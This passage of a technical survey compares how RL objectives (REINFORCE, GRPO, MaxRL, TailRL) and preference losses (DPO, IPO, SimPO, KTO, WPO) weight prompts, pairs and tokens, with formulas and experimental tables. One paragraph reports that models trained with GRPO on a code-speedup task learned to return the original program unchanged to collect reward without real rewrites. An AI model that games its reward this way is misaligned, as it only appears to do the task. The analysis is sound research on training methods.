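Supervised classification usually maximises the log-probability of the right label. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same objective, $\log p$, to tasks where a checker can only say whether a sampled answer is right. They call the method MaxRL. It uses the fact that the gradient of $\log p$ is a sum over pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right:

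$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k$$

REINFORCE follows only the first term. Averaging the gradients of the right answers in a group of $T$ samples, which is what online rejection sampling does, gives the first $T$ terms exactly on average. More samples therefore make REINFORCE less noisy, whereas in MaxRL they also change the objective. To reduce noise, MaxRL subtracts a baseline, so a batch with two right answers out of eight gives them a weight of 3 each and the wrong ones −1. (The released version also skips groups with no right answer, which costs one term of the sum.)

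All these methods multiply $\nabla_\theta p$ by a weight that depends only on the pass rate. The table gives the weight for a hard, a medium and an easy prompt.

| Method | Weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, $T=16$ | $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

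The GRPO formula that makes GRPO and MaxRL look similar on the hard prompt assumes very large groups. With groups of 16, the sum for $\kappa$ gives GRPO a weight of only 3.7 at $p=0.01$ and 1.9 at $p=0.5$. On such a hard prompt, most groups that provide any training signal contain one right answer, and GRPO gives that answer a weight of 3.9, compared with 16 under rejection sampling. At practical group sizes, MaxRL gives a very hard prompt about four times as much weight as GRPO does.

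### Two descriptions of GRPO that seem to conflict

Tajwar and colleagues note that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy prompts, as the last column shows. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) write that GRPO gives less weight to both very easy and very hard prompts. Both statements are correct because the weights apply to different quantities.

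Let $g_+$ be the average log-probability gradient of the right answers to a prompt and $g_-$ that of the wrong ones. Heckel and colleagues put the weight on the difference $g_+-g_-$. The policy gradient identity gives $\nabla_\theta p=p\,g_+$, and the log-probability gradients of all answers average to zero, so $p\,g_++(1-p)\,g_-=0$. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)\,(g_+-g_-)$$

Converting from one description to the other therefore introduces a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the middling prompt and about 0.01 for the other two.

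| Method | Weight on $g_+-g_-$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL, $T=16$ | $(1-p)(1-(1-p)^T)$ | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The second table is the better guide to how far a prompt moves the parameters. In a toy policy with one right and one wrong answer, $g_+-g_-$ has the same length at every pass rate, so the size of the update is proportional to the numbers in the table. A measurement by Tajwar and colleagues on an image classifier supports this, since GRPO's largest gradients came from images with a pass rate near 50% and hard images gave very small ones. GRPO therefore gives easy prompts extra weight only in comparison with REINFORCE, which gives them almost no weight.

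### When the choice should matter

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to the pass rate. With a single prompt, every increasing $h$ gives the same optimization problem. With many prompts, a flexible enough model can bring every pass rate to one, which is the best outcome under any $h$. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between hinge loss and log loss in classification, which lead to comparable classifiers when there is plenty of data. They allow that $h$ may affect the course of training and that the best choice may vary with the task.

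Their argument about the optimum fails if the model cannot solve every prompt. A small model may have to give up some success on one prompt to gain some on another, and $h$ then determines how much is worth giving up. Suppose a model can represent only one of these two policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the easy prompt | 95% | 70% |
| Pass rate on the hard prompt | 5% | 25% |
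| Average $p$ (REINFORCE) | **0.50** | 0.475 |
| Average $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | **1.57** | 1.51 |
| Average $\log p$ (maximum likelihood) | −1.52 | **−0.87** |
| Average pass@16 | 78% | **99%** |

A scores higher under REINFORCE and GRPO, while B scores higher under maximum likelihood. A is slightly better for a user who reads one answer, but B is much better for a user who can draw 16 answers and test them all.

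Even a model with ample capacity trains for a limited number of steps. Heckel and colleagues analyse an idealised learner whose every step maximises the weighted advantage minus a KL cost for moving away from the previous policy. With many small steps, a prompt's pass rate follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac1\beta\,p(1-p)\,w(p)$$

where $w$ is the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$. Under REINFORCE's constant weight, going from 1% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 99%. With maximum likelihood's $1/p$, the first half of the journey takes only 15% of the time. If training stops early, maximum likelihood will have got more of the hard prompts moving and left more of the half-solved ones unfinished.

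Both effects require prompts of varied difficulty, since $w(p)$ is otherwise the same for every prompt and only changes the step size.

### Maximum likelihood in practice

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network samples a class for each image and gets a reward of one if it is right. Because the network also gives the exact probability of the right class, the researchers could train another copy by ordinary maximum likelihood for comparison. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL did about as well as that copy. GRPO improved but did worse than both, and REINFORCE hardly improved.

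REINFORCE may have failed more because of its step size than because of how it weights hard and easy images. An untrained network gets each image right about 0.1% of the time, so all the images start out equally hard. At that pass rate, MaxRL with 1,024 samples makes the gradient about 640 times as large as REINFORCE's. The researchers tried learning rates only up to ten times the one they used, and their optimizer, unlike Adam, does not rescale small gradients. They also caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch.

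The language-model experiments are more informative because their prompts varied in difficulty. In one, a transformer with three million parameters learned to solve mazes written as text, training on a million different mazes. In another, a chat model with 360 million parameters trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives percentages on held-out problems. PKPO trains directly on pass@$k$, here with $k=16$.

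| | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, pass@1 | 39.6 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Mazes, pass@16 | 41.3 | 76.7 | 92.2 |
| Mazes, pass@256 | 43.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 40.1 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1024 | 48.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

In every run, the policy wrote its own answers and the same kind of check graded them, so the weights alone caused these large effects. Limited capacity is a hard way to explain them. If the model could improve on some mazes only by getting worse at others, a method that maximises pass@1 should score highest on pass@1. Yet in a separate set of maze runs, the leave-one-out method, which maximises pass@1, scored lower on it with 128 samples per maze than MaxRL did with four. PKPO likewise scored lower than MaxRL on pass@16, the metric PKPO targets. Overfitting is an unlikely cause in the mazes, because training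 did not repeat them. The remaining explanation is that MaxRL had more prompts to learn from, because it found at least one right answer for a larger share of the training prompts throughout training.

On GSM8K, GRPO and the leave-one-out method reached their best pass@1 after about ten epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 epochs and was still improving at the end of training. By then, GRPO and the leave-one-out method had driven most training problems to a pass rate of zero or one, while MaxRL still had problems at every level in between. If the experiment had stopped after ten epochs, GRPO would have looked best on pass@1 alone.

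Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that the upturn in GRPO's weight on easy prompts contributes to its poor pass@$k$. In their appendix, they also train with $h=\sqrt p$, whose weight rises on hard prompts at the same rate as GRPO's but has no upturn on easy ones. On GSM8K, $h=\sqrt p$ was about 20 points behind MaxRL at pass@2048, while GRPO was about 35 points behind at pass@1024. If the two gaps are roughly comparable despite the different values of $k$, the upturn explains some of GRPO's deficit, but most of it comes from giving hard prompts too little weight.

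The differences were smaller in larger models. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. Its pass@$k$ was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight comparisons. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 23 before training, 23 after GRPO and 27 after MaxRL. The gain is smaller for a user who cannot check the answers. When the most common of the 4,096 answers to each problem was taken as final, the model got seven problems right after GRPO and eight after MaxRL.

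A report from outside the group, *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), describes using MaxRL's weighting to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write and solve its own programming problems. In early runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference between this weighting and GRPO's. These runs were exploratory, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence against the results above, but they suggest that MaxRL's weighting does not always help.

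### Weak and strong starting models

Heckel and colleagues tested several rules that favour hard prompts and found that the benefit depends on where training starts. The simplest rule, Linear-R, weights each prompt by $1/p$, as maximum likelihood does. These are the same weights as MaxRL's, except that Linear-R also trains on prompts that got no right answer, which a later section discusses.

Two experiments started from base models that could barely do the task. On TinyZero, a set of arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B initially got 2.5% of answers right. All the weighting rules raised this to about 74% within 150 to 200 steps. GRPO and the leave-one-out method stalled there, while the rules that favour hard prompts went on to about 80%. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave the same result. Many puzzles still had very low pass rates after 220 steps, so these rules still had hard prompts to favour.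 On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B started at 1.3%, and a rule that favours hard prompts did only slightly better than GRPO.

Training on prompts with no right answer accounts for some of the TinyZero gain. When the researchers gave those prompts zero weight under one of their rules, the model did worse but still beat GRPO.

A fourth rule in the TinyZero comparison, Uniform-R, gives $g_+-g_-$ the same weight at every pass rate, which amounts to a weight of $1/(p(1-p))$ on $\nabla_\theta p$. A prompt with a 1% pass rate then gets about the same weight as under Linear-R, but a prompt with a 99% pass rate gets that same large weight. Uniform-R stalled at 74%, as did GRPO. Giving hard prompts a large weight apparently did not prevent the stall when easy prompts got an equally large one.

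The other two experiments started from models that had already been through supervised training. Under every rule, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model also performed about the same after training with each rule. The rules differ most on problems with a low but nonzero pass rate, and by step 90 hardly any MATH problems were in that range.

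This result differs from the GSM8K result for MaxRL, although both experiments started from a model with supervised training. Heckel and colleagues trained on MATH for four passes and measured only pass@1. Tajwar and colleagues saw no lead in pass@1 until about the thirtieth pass, and most of their gain was at large $k$. The results are compatible if the weighting rule affects which problems a model can solve at all before it affects how reliably the model solves them.

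Heckel and colleagues also ask which weight raises a prompt's pass rate fastest. In their equation, larger weights are always faster, so the comparison holds the total $\int w(p)\,dp$ fixed. The time needed, measured in updates, is $\beta\int dp/(p(1-p)\,w(p))$. It is shortest when $w$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's weight, though its advantage over the others is modest. When right answers are rare, most of the work is sampling until one turns up, which takes about $1/p$ attempts. If time is measured in samples instead, the best weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which is close to maximum likelihood's on hard prompts. The calculation treats each prompt separately, so it covers speed but not trade-offs between prompts.

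### Whether to go as far as maximum likelihood

The proof does not require $\log p$ specifically. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ gives REINFORCE, $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values give hard prompts even more weight. For every $\gamma$, a formula turns the number of correct answers in a group into a weight, without bias relative to a version of the objective suited to that group size.

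REINFORCE multiplies the average gradient of a group's right answers by the share of answers that were right, so a group with one success in 32 gets 1/32 of the weight of a group with 32 successes. At $\gamma=1$, the multiplier is one regardless of the number of successes. Above $\gamma=1$, the groups with the fewest successes get the largest multiplier. Their averages come from only one or two right answers, so the noisiest estimates get the most weight.

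Zheng argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on how easily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and on the measure of success. To compare values of $\gamma$ fairly, Zheng gives every update the same length and calculates how much a single step improves the measure. Equal weights, which give REINFORCE, always do best on pass@1 in this comparison because REINFORCE follows the gradient of pass@1. MaxRL's lead in pass@1 must therefore build up over many steps, as hard prompts that got extra weight early begin to yield right answers. Choosing $\gamma$ by its effect on the next step could miss this. Zheng's argument is theoretical, and it remains unclear how much tuning $\gamma$ would help in a real training run.

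### Rewards with more than two values

The proof applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. The average update can then push only toward a higher probability of a right answer. If an answer can score 0, 1 or 2, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reward can change independently. GRPO's average update in a large group is $\nabla_\theta\mu/\sigma$, which in general is not the gradient of any function unless $\sigma$ is determined by $\mu$. REINFORCE still follows the gradient of $\mu$, and dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation gives the gradient of $\log\mu$. Tajwar and colleagues tried dividing by the mean on mazes that gave more reward for shorter paths, and it did much better than GRPO.

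The logarithm of the mean does not distinguish a policy that always scores 0.5 from one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL in a way that does. A threshold $\tau$ turns any reward between 0 and 1 into a right-or-wrong one, according to whether the response scores above $\tau$. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average log-probability of success over all thresholds:

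$$\int_0^1\log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

Responses that pass a threshold share its weight equally. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them pass every threshold below 0.5, so each gets 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Only the best response passes the thresholds between 0.5 and 1, so it gets another 0.5, for a total of about 0.67. That is four times the weight of a response that scored half as much. Unlike the rules above, this one changes the relative weights of responses to the same prompt, as well as how much each prompt counts.

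Ramasubramanian and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with starting models that found a shortest path between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. TailRL improved even the weakest of these models, which GRPO and the leave-one-out method did not reliably improve. The gap was smaller for stronger starting models, consistent with the results of Heckel and colleagues. In a task where models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to click on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and the leave-one-out method had similar pass@1. But TailRL needed only eight samples with the smaller model, and four with the larger, to match the leave-one-out method's success rate with 1,024 samples.

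In their last experiment, the methods differed in behaviour as well as in scores. Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one, so returning the original program unchanged gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and the leave-one-out method learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their answers were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes but kept trying real rewrites, and its average reward reached 2.92. The leave-one-out method maximises average reward, so its model had got stuck on copying even though it could have reached a policy that was better by that same measure.

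## Whether preference losses are more than weights on pairs

The weighting rules in the last section applied to answers that a check had marked right or wrong. DPO and many related methods instead learn from pairs of responses, where a judge chose one and rejected the other. If the weights view also holds for pairs, these methods should differ only in how much weight they give each pair.

### The weight inside DPO

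Let $\Delta$ be the *margin* of a pair, the amount by which the chosen response has gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the chain rule gives this update:

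$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the weight on the pair. The reference model appears only in that weight, so it affects how hard DPO pushes on a pair but not in which direction.

At $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by a margin of −20 gets a weight of 0.88. A pair with a margin of zero gets 0.50, and a pair the policy has already learned, with a margin of +20, gets 0.12. A margin of 20 means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of almost 500 million, but over 200 tokens that is only about 10% per token.

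Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so DPO begins with equal weights, which spread out only as the margins do (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). Several of the experiments below used $\beta=0.01$. At that setting, margins of −20 and +20 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the weights stay nearly equal until the margins reach the hundreds.

### How other losses weight the same pair

Replacing $-\log\sigma$ with another function of the margin changes the weight but not the bracketed term. *Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) calls this function the link function. It is logistic for DPO, a square for identity preference optimization (IPO) and a hinge for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which also adds a supervised loss. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights for DPO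 and IPO side by side.

Two other methods change more than the link function. SimPO uses no reference model and replaces the margin with $m$, the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and compares each response's implicit reward $r$ with a baseline $z$.

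The table shows each weight divided by its value at a margin of zero, so that only the shape of each rule matters. The values use $\beta=0.1$ and a hinge at $\delta=1$. For SimPO, they use $\beta=10$, $\gamma=1$ and two 200-token responses with equal probability under the reference model. For KTO, the margin is the log-ratio of a single desirable response, and the baseline is zero.

| Method | Weight | Margin −20 | Margin 0 | Margin +20 |
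|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 |
| IPO | $1/(2\beta)-\Delta$ | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| SLiC | 1 if $\beta\Delta<\delta$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SimPO | $\sigma(\gamma-\beta m)$ | 1.20 | 1 | 0.68 |
| KTO | $\sigma(r-z)\,\sigma(z-r)$ | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |

The methods differ most on pairs the model has already learned. DPO and SimPO keep pushing the two responses apart with smaller and smaller updates, while SLiC stops once the gap reaches a fixed margin. IPO's weight changes sign when the gap passes its target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 here, and updates beyond that point bring the responses back together. IPO therefore has a finite solution even when each pair has only one label, whereas DPO's loss in that case keeps falling as the gap grows.

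Mislabelled pairs and very hard pairs both tend to have negative margins, because what the policy learns from other pairs pushes them the wrong way. A formula that depends only on the margin therefore has to treat them alike. DPO can at most double its starting weight on such a pair. IPO's weight grows without limit, so a few wrong labels could dominate a batch. SLiC pushes with constant strength, and SimPO, at these settings, with at most 37% more than at zero. KTO nearly ignores extreme cases, which helps if the label is wrong and wastes the example if it is merely hard. (This follows KTO's original loss, which uses a plain sigmoid. Some summaries give it a log-sigmoid, which would make its weight behave like DPO's.)

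Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, applied a weight shaped like KTO's to pairs. If $p$ is the policy's probability of the chosen response divided by its total probability for the two responses, their weight is $p(1-p)$. This weight doesn't subtract a reference model's log-probabilities, so a lead of 10 in log-probability for either response cuts it to less than a 5,000th of its maximum. They found that training with this weight was slower than with DPO, and proposed starting with the DPO-like weight $1-p$ and switching later. On standard benchmarks, their method and DPO both averaged 62.0%, compared with 59.1% for IPO and 58.3% before preference training. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the scores may not reflect differences in how the models answer people.

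### What happens when the weight is constant

Without the sigmoid, every pair keeps the same weight throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this version, which they called unlikelihood training, and the model degenerated. Asked to summarise forum posts, it repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to the unlimited pressure to make rejected responses less likely.

Later work suggests that constant weights are risky but can still work. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, divided DPO's loss by $\beta$ and let $\beta$ go to zero, which gives every pair a constant weight of one half. Training was less stable than with any positive $\beta$, but the model's loss on held-out pairs was among the lowest of the runs compared. That loss measures how well the model ranks pairs, so it is weak evidence about the quality of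 the text. Because the weight never falls, something else has to limit how far training pushes the two responses in a pair apart, such as the learning-rate schedule or the number of steps.

A similar failure may explain why SimPO did badly at a high $\gamma$ in *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Pythia-2.8B, trained with $\beta=2$ on pairs with a small reward gap, had a win rate of 49.5% at $\gamma=1$ and 3.2% at $\gamma=6$. SimPO's weight falls to one half when $m=\gamma/\beta$. At $\gamma=1$, this happens once the chosen response's tokens are on average 1.6 times as probable as the rejected one's. At $\gamma=6$, they have to be 20 times as probable, so the weight hardly falls during training.

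On pairs with a large gap, varying $\gamma$ over the same range changed the win rate by only about one point. Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the gaps in the data. But they also used $\beta=10$ for those pairs, so the value of $m$ at which the weight halves rose only from 0.1 to 0.6. The difference in $\beta$ could explain much of the contrast.

### Beta changes the weights and the step size

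Fan and colleagues argue that $\beta$ acts as a filter on pairs. If the chosen response leads by 0.5 in log-probability per token and $\gamma$ is ignored, SimPO's weight is 0.08 at $\beta=5$ and 0.007 at $\beta=10$. The larger $\beta$ in effect drops this pair from training and gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. They use this to explain why the best $\beta$ depended on the data in an earlier study of DPO. In that study, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small gap and raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large one.

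Kruzhilov shows that such comparisons change two things at once, because $\beta$ also multiplies the whole DPO gradient. In runs with plain gradient descent on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% across a twentyfold range. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. The final margin is then

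$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

With $\tau=0.0006$, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, training makes almost no progress at $\beta=0.001$. The final margin is about 424 at $\beta=0.002$, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The measured drift followed the same pattern. Models with very small $\beta$ stayed near the reference model, and the KL divergence per token fell from 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$ to 0.54 at 0.01. At a fixed learning rate, then, a smaller $\beta$ can keep the policy closer to the reference model, although it is supposed to let the policy move further away.

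Two further runs had different values of $\beta$ but the same product of $\beta$ and learning rate. Their loss curves nearly coincided, yet one model had drifted about three times as far as the other, and their win rates differed by about 14 points. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ removes $\beta$'s effect on step size without changing the optimum. Kruzhilov found no significant difference in performance between this rescaled loss and ordinary DPO over eight seeds when the learning rate was adjusted to match. The adaptive optimizers that most developers use hide much of $\beta$'s effect on step size, except when $\beta$ is very small.

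### Which components improve on DPO

By 2024 researchers had claimed that many variants of DPO beat the original, so Zhao, Winata and colleagues sorted the variants' changes into seven components and tested them in one setup. Four of the components affect only the weight on a pair: the link function, a constant margin subtracted inside it, the choice of reference model, and a scaling factor that varies with the context. The fifth, length normalisation, divides each response's log-probability by its length, so it weights the two responses in a pair differently. The last two are rejection sampling, which changes the pairs, and a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

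After separate hyperparameter searches, DPO's logistic link did better than IPO's square. Subtracting a constant margin made DPO steadily worse as the margin grew. The final recipe, RainbowPO, keeps the logistic link, length normalisation and contextual scaling, and uses a modified reference model. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length. (Win rates in the rest of this section are length-controlled scores on this benchmark unless noted.)

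SimPO needs a margin although DPO does not, and one explanation is that the margin replaces the missing reference model. DPO compares the policy's preference between two responses with the reference model's preference, which varies from pair to pair. SimPO compares it with the same constant for every pair, as if it had a reference model that always preferred the chosen response by a fixed amount per token. RainbowPO mixes this imaginary reference with the real one, and the mixture did better than either alone.

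Margins can help more when they carry information about individual pairs, which the constant margin that failed to help DPO did not. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained three models to describe limb movements, using pairs graded by how serious the rejected description's errors were. The grade could set a fixed multiplier on the pair's loss or a margin inside the sigmoid. The multiplier alone raised the main accuracy score by 0.3 to 1.1 points and the margin alone by 0.4 to 1.9, and the margin did better for all three models. Both devices change only the weight on a pair, but a margin keeps the weight high until the policy has separated the responses by the required amount.

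### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

Most public preference datasets contain responses from other models. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, try to make such data resemble on-policy data by changing the weights. Imagine sampling two responses from the current policy and keeping them only if the dataset already has a label for that pair. After many draws, each pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, so that product is the weight DPO would need. For long responses the product is vanishingly small and varies enormously, so weighted preference optimization (WPO) uses an average per token instead:

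$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The pair's weight is the product of this quantity for its two responses. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The denominator is 0.54, so the three tokens contribute factors of 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. A response in which every token was like the second one would get a weight of 0.37. Without the denominator, responses to prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens would get low weights even if they were sampled from the policy.

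WPO multiplies the DPO loss by a weight, and no gradient flows through that weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO therefore still optimises only the relative margin, as DPO does. The table gives win rates averaged over five seeds. The mixed data combine samples from the model's own starting checkpoint with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Starting model and data | DPO | WPO |
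|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B, mixed data | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, other models' responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed data | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The pairs and labels are the same within each row, so only the weights explain the gains of 2 to 6 points. The Llama model gained less from WPO on the mixed data, as expected if WPO corrects for responses the policy would rarely write.

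### Whether to drop the hardest pairs

DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs it ranks most wrongly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that many of these pairs should get no weight. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. After three such splits, they kept the easiest 50% of pairs, those with the lowest average loss. In their tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving out the hardest pairs improved the results, and sorting the remaining pairs from easy to hard added little.

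The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues report that a Mistral model's win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO to 27.1% with their method, Selective DPO. But they took the DPO figure from an earlier paper. Zhou and colleagues ran DPO themselves on a similar Mistral model with the same preference dataset and got 20.6%, which would cut the gain from 12 points to about 6.5. Gao and colleagues also note that their method tends to favour longer answers.

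Earlier work had suggested that hard pairs might be mislabelled. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, but performance did not recover. This result doesn't rule out mislabelling, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would make three quarters wrong. A better test used a separate reward model to choose which labels to flip, and the Mistral win rate rose only from 15.1% to 15.4%. Label smoothing was no more effective. It assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong and makes DPO's weight change sign at a finite margin, as IPO's does.

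Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with a smaller model's. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that a pair's value depends on the model, the training settings and the loss as well as on the pair.

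Other studies agree that hard pairs train models poorly but disagree about what to do with them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided a dataset by the gap between the two responses' ratings and got better results from pairs with larger gaps, but it argues for keeping the close pairs and handling them differently. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that difficult prompts, where the model's own samples score badly on average, contribute little.

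Two other methods favor hard pairs instead. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) increases the weight on pairs that a reward model scores closely and reduces it on pairs with a large gap, to prevent overconfidence. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward. Since DPO's loss on a pair rises as that gap falls, this rule is nearly the reverse of Selective DPO. However, it measures the gap with an already aligned model, while Selective DPO uses one trained on half of the dataset, so different pairs may count as hard under each. Until someone compares both methods on the same model and data, there is no good basis for a general rule about hard pairs.

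### Weights on tokens within a pair

A rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. A solution to a math problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, yet DPO lowers the probability of all ten. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) estimate which tokens in a rejected response would be harmful to suppress. They take the dot product of the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. A large positive product means that making the token less likely would also make responses the judges preferred less likely, so the token gets a smaller weight.

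In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 209,000 pairs, the token-weighted version of DPO scored an average of 0.97 points higher than standard DPO on 11 benchmarks of math, reasoning, coding and question answering. The advantage grew at lower $\beta$, where DPO got much worse and the token-weighted version kept improving. The formula keeps every rejected token's weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it also reduces the total penalty on the rejected response.

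Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a different rule to deal with wrong labels. It gives each token a weight proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert)$, where $\eta$ is the chance that the pair's label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is the part of the margin that comes from position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule acts. Since $\eta$ is the same for the whole pair, the weights within a pair differ only with the size of each position's gradient. The rule limits the damage from a wrong label, but it does not identify the wrong tokens. In practice, they replace the gradient with a comparison of how the tokens rank by log-probability, which takes less compute. On two preference datasets with several kinds of label noise, they report better results than methods that treat each response as a whole.

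The weights in *PORT* also apply to positions, so the tenth token of the chosen response shares a weight with the tenth token of the rejected one, even if the two responses are unrelated at that point. *GAW-PO* avoids this by weighting only the rejected tokens.

### What remains when the pair weights match

Two of these losses would make identical updates if their weights for every pair matched at every step and neither normalised by length or added a supervised term. Both would push the two responses in a pair equally hard in opposite directions, whatever the pair's weight. The toy policy from the first section, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, shows the effect when the judge prefers C to B.

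| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Pair, C over B, weight 0.5 | 63% | 19% | 17% |
| Supervised update on C alone, weight 0.5 | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Both updates raise C's probability by about the same amount. The pair update takes that probability from B and also slightly raises A, which nobody judged, while the supervised update takes it from A. Length normalisation, an added supervised loss and token weights can all change these shifts, because they let the two responses have different weights. In a large network, the coupling can even lower the probability of the chosen response, as a later section discusses.

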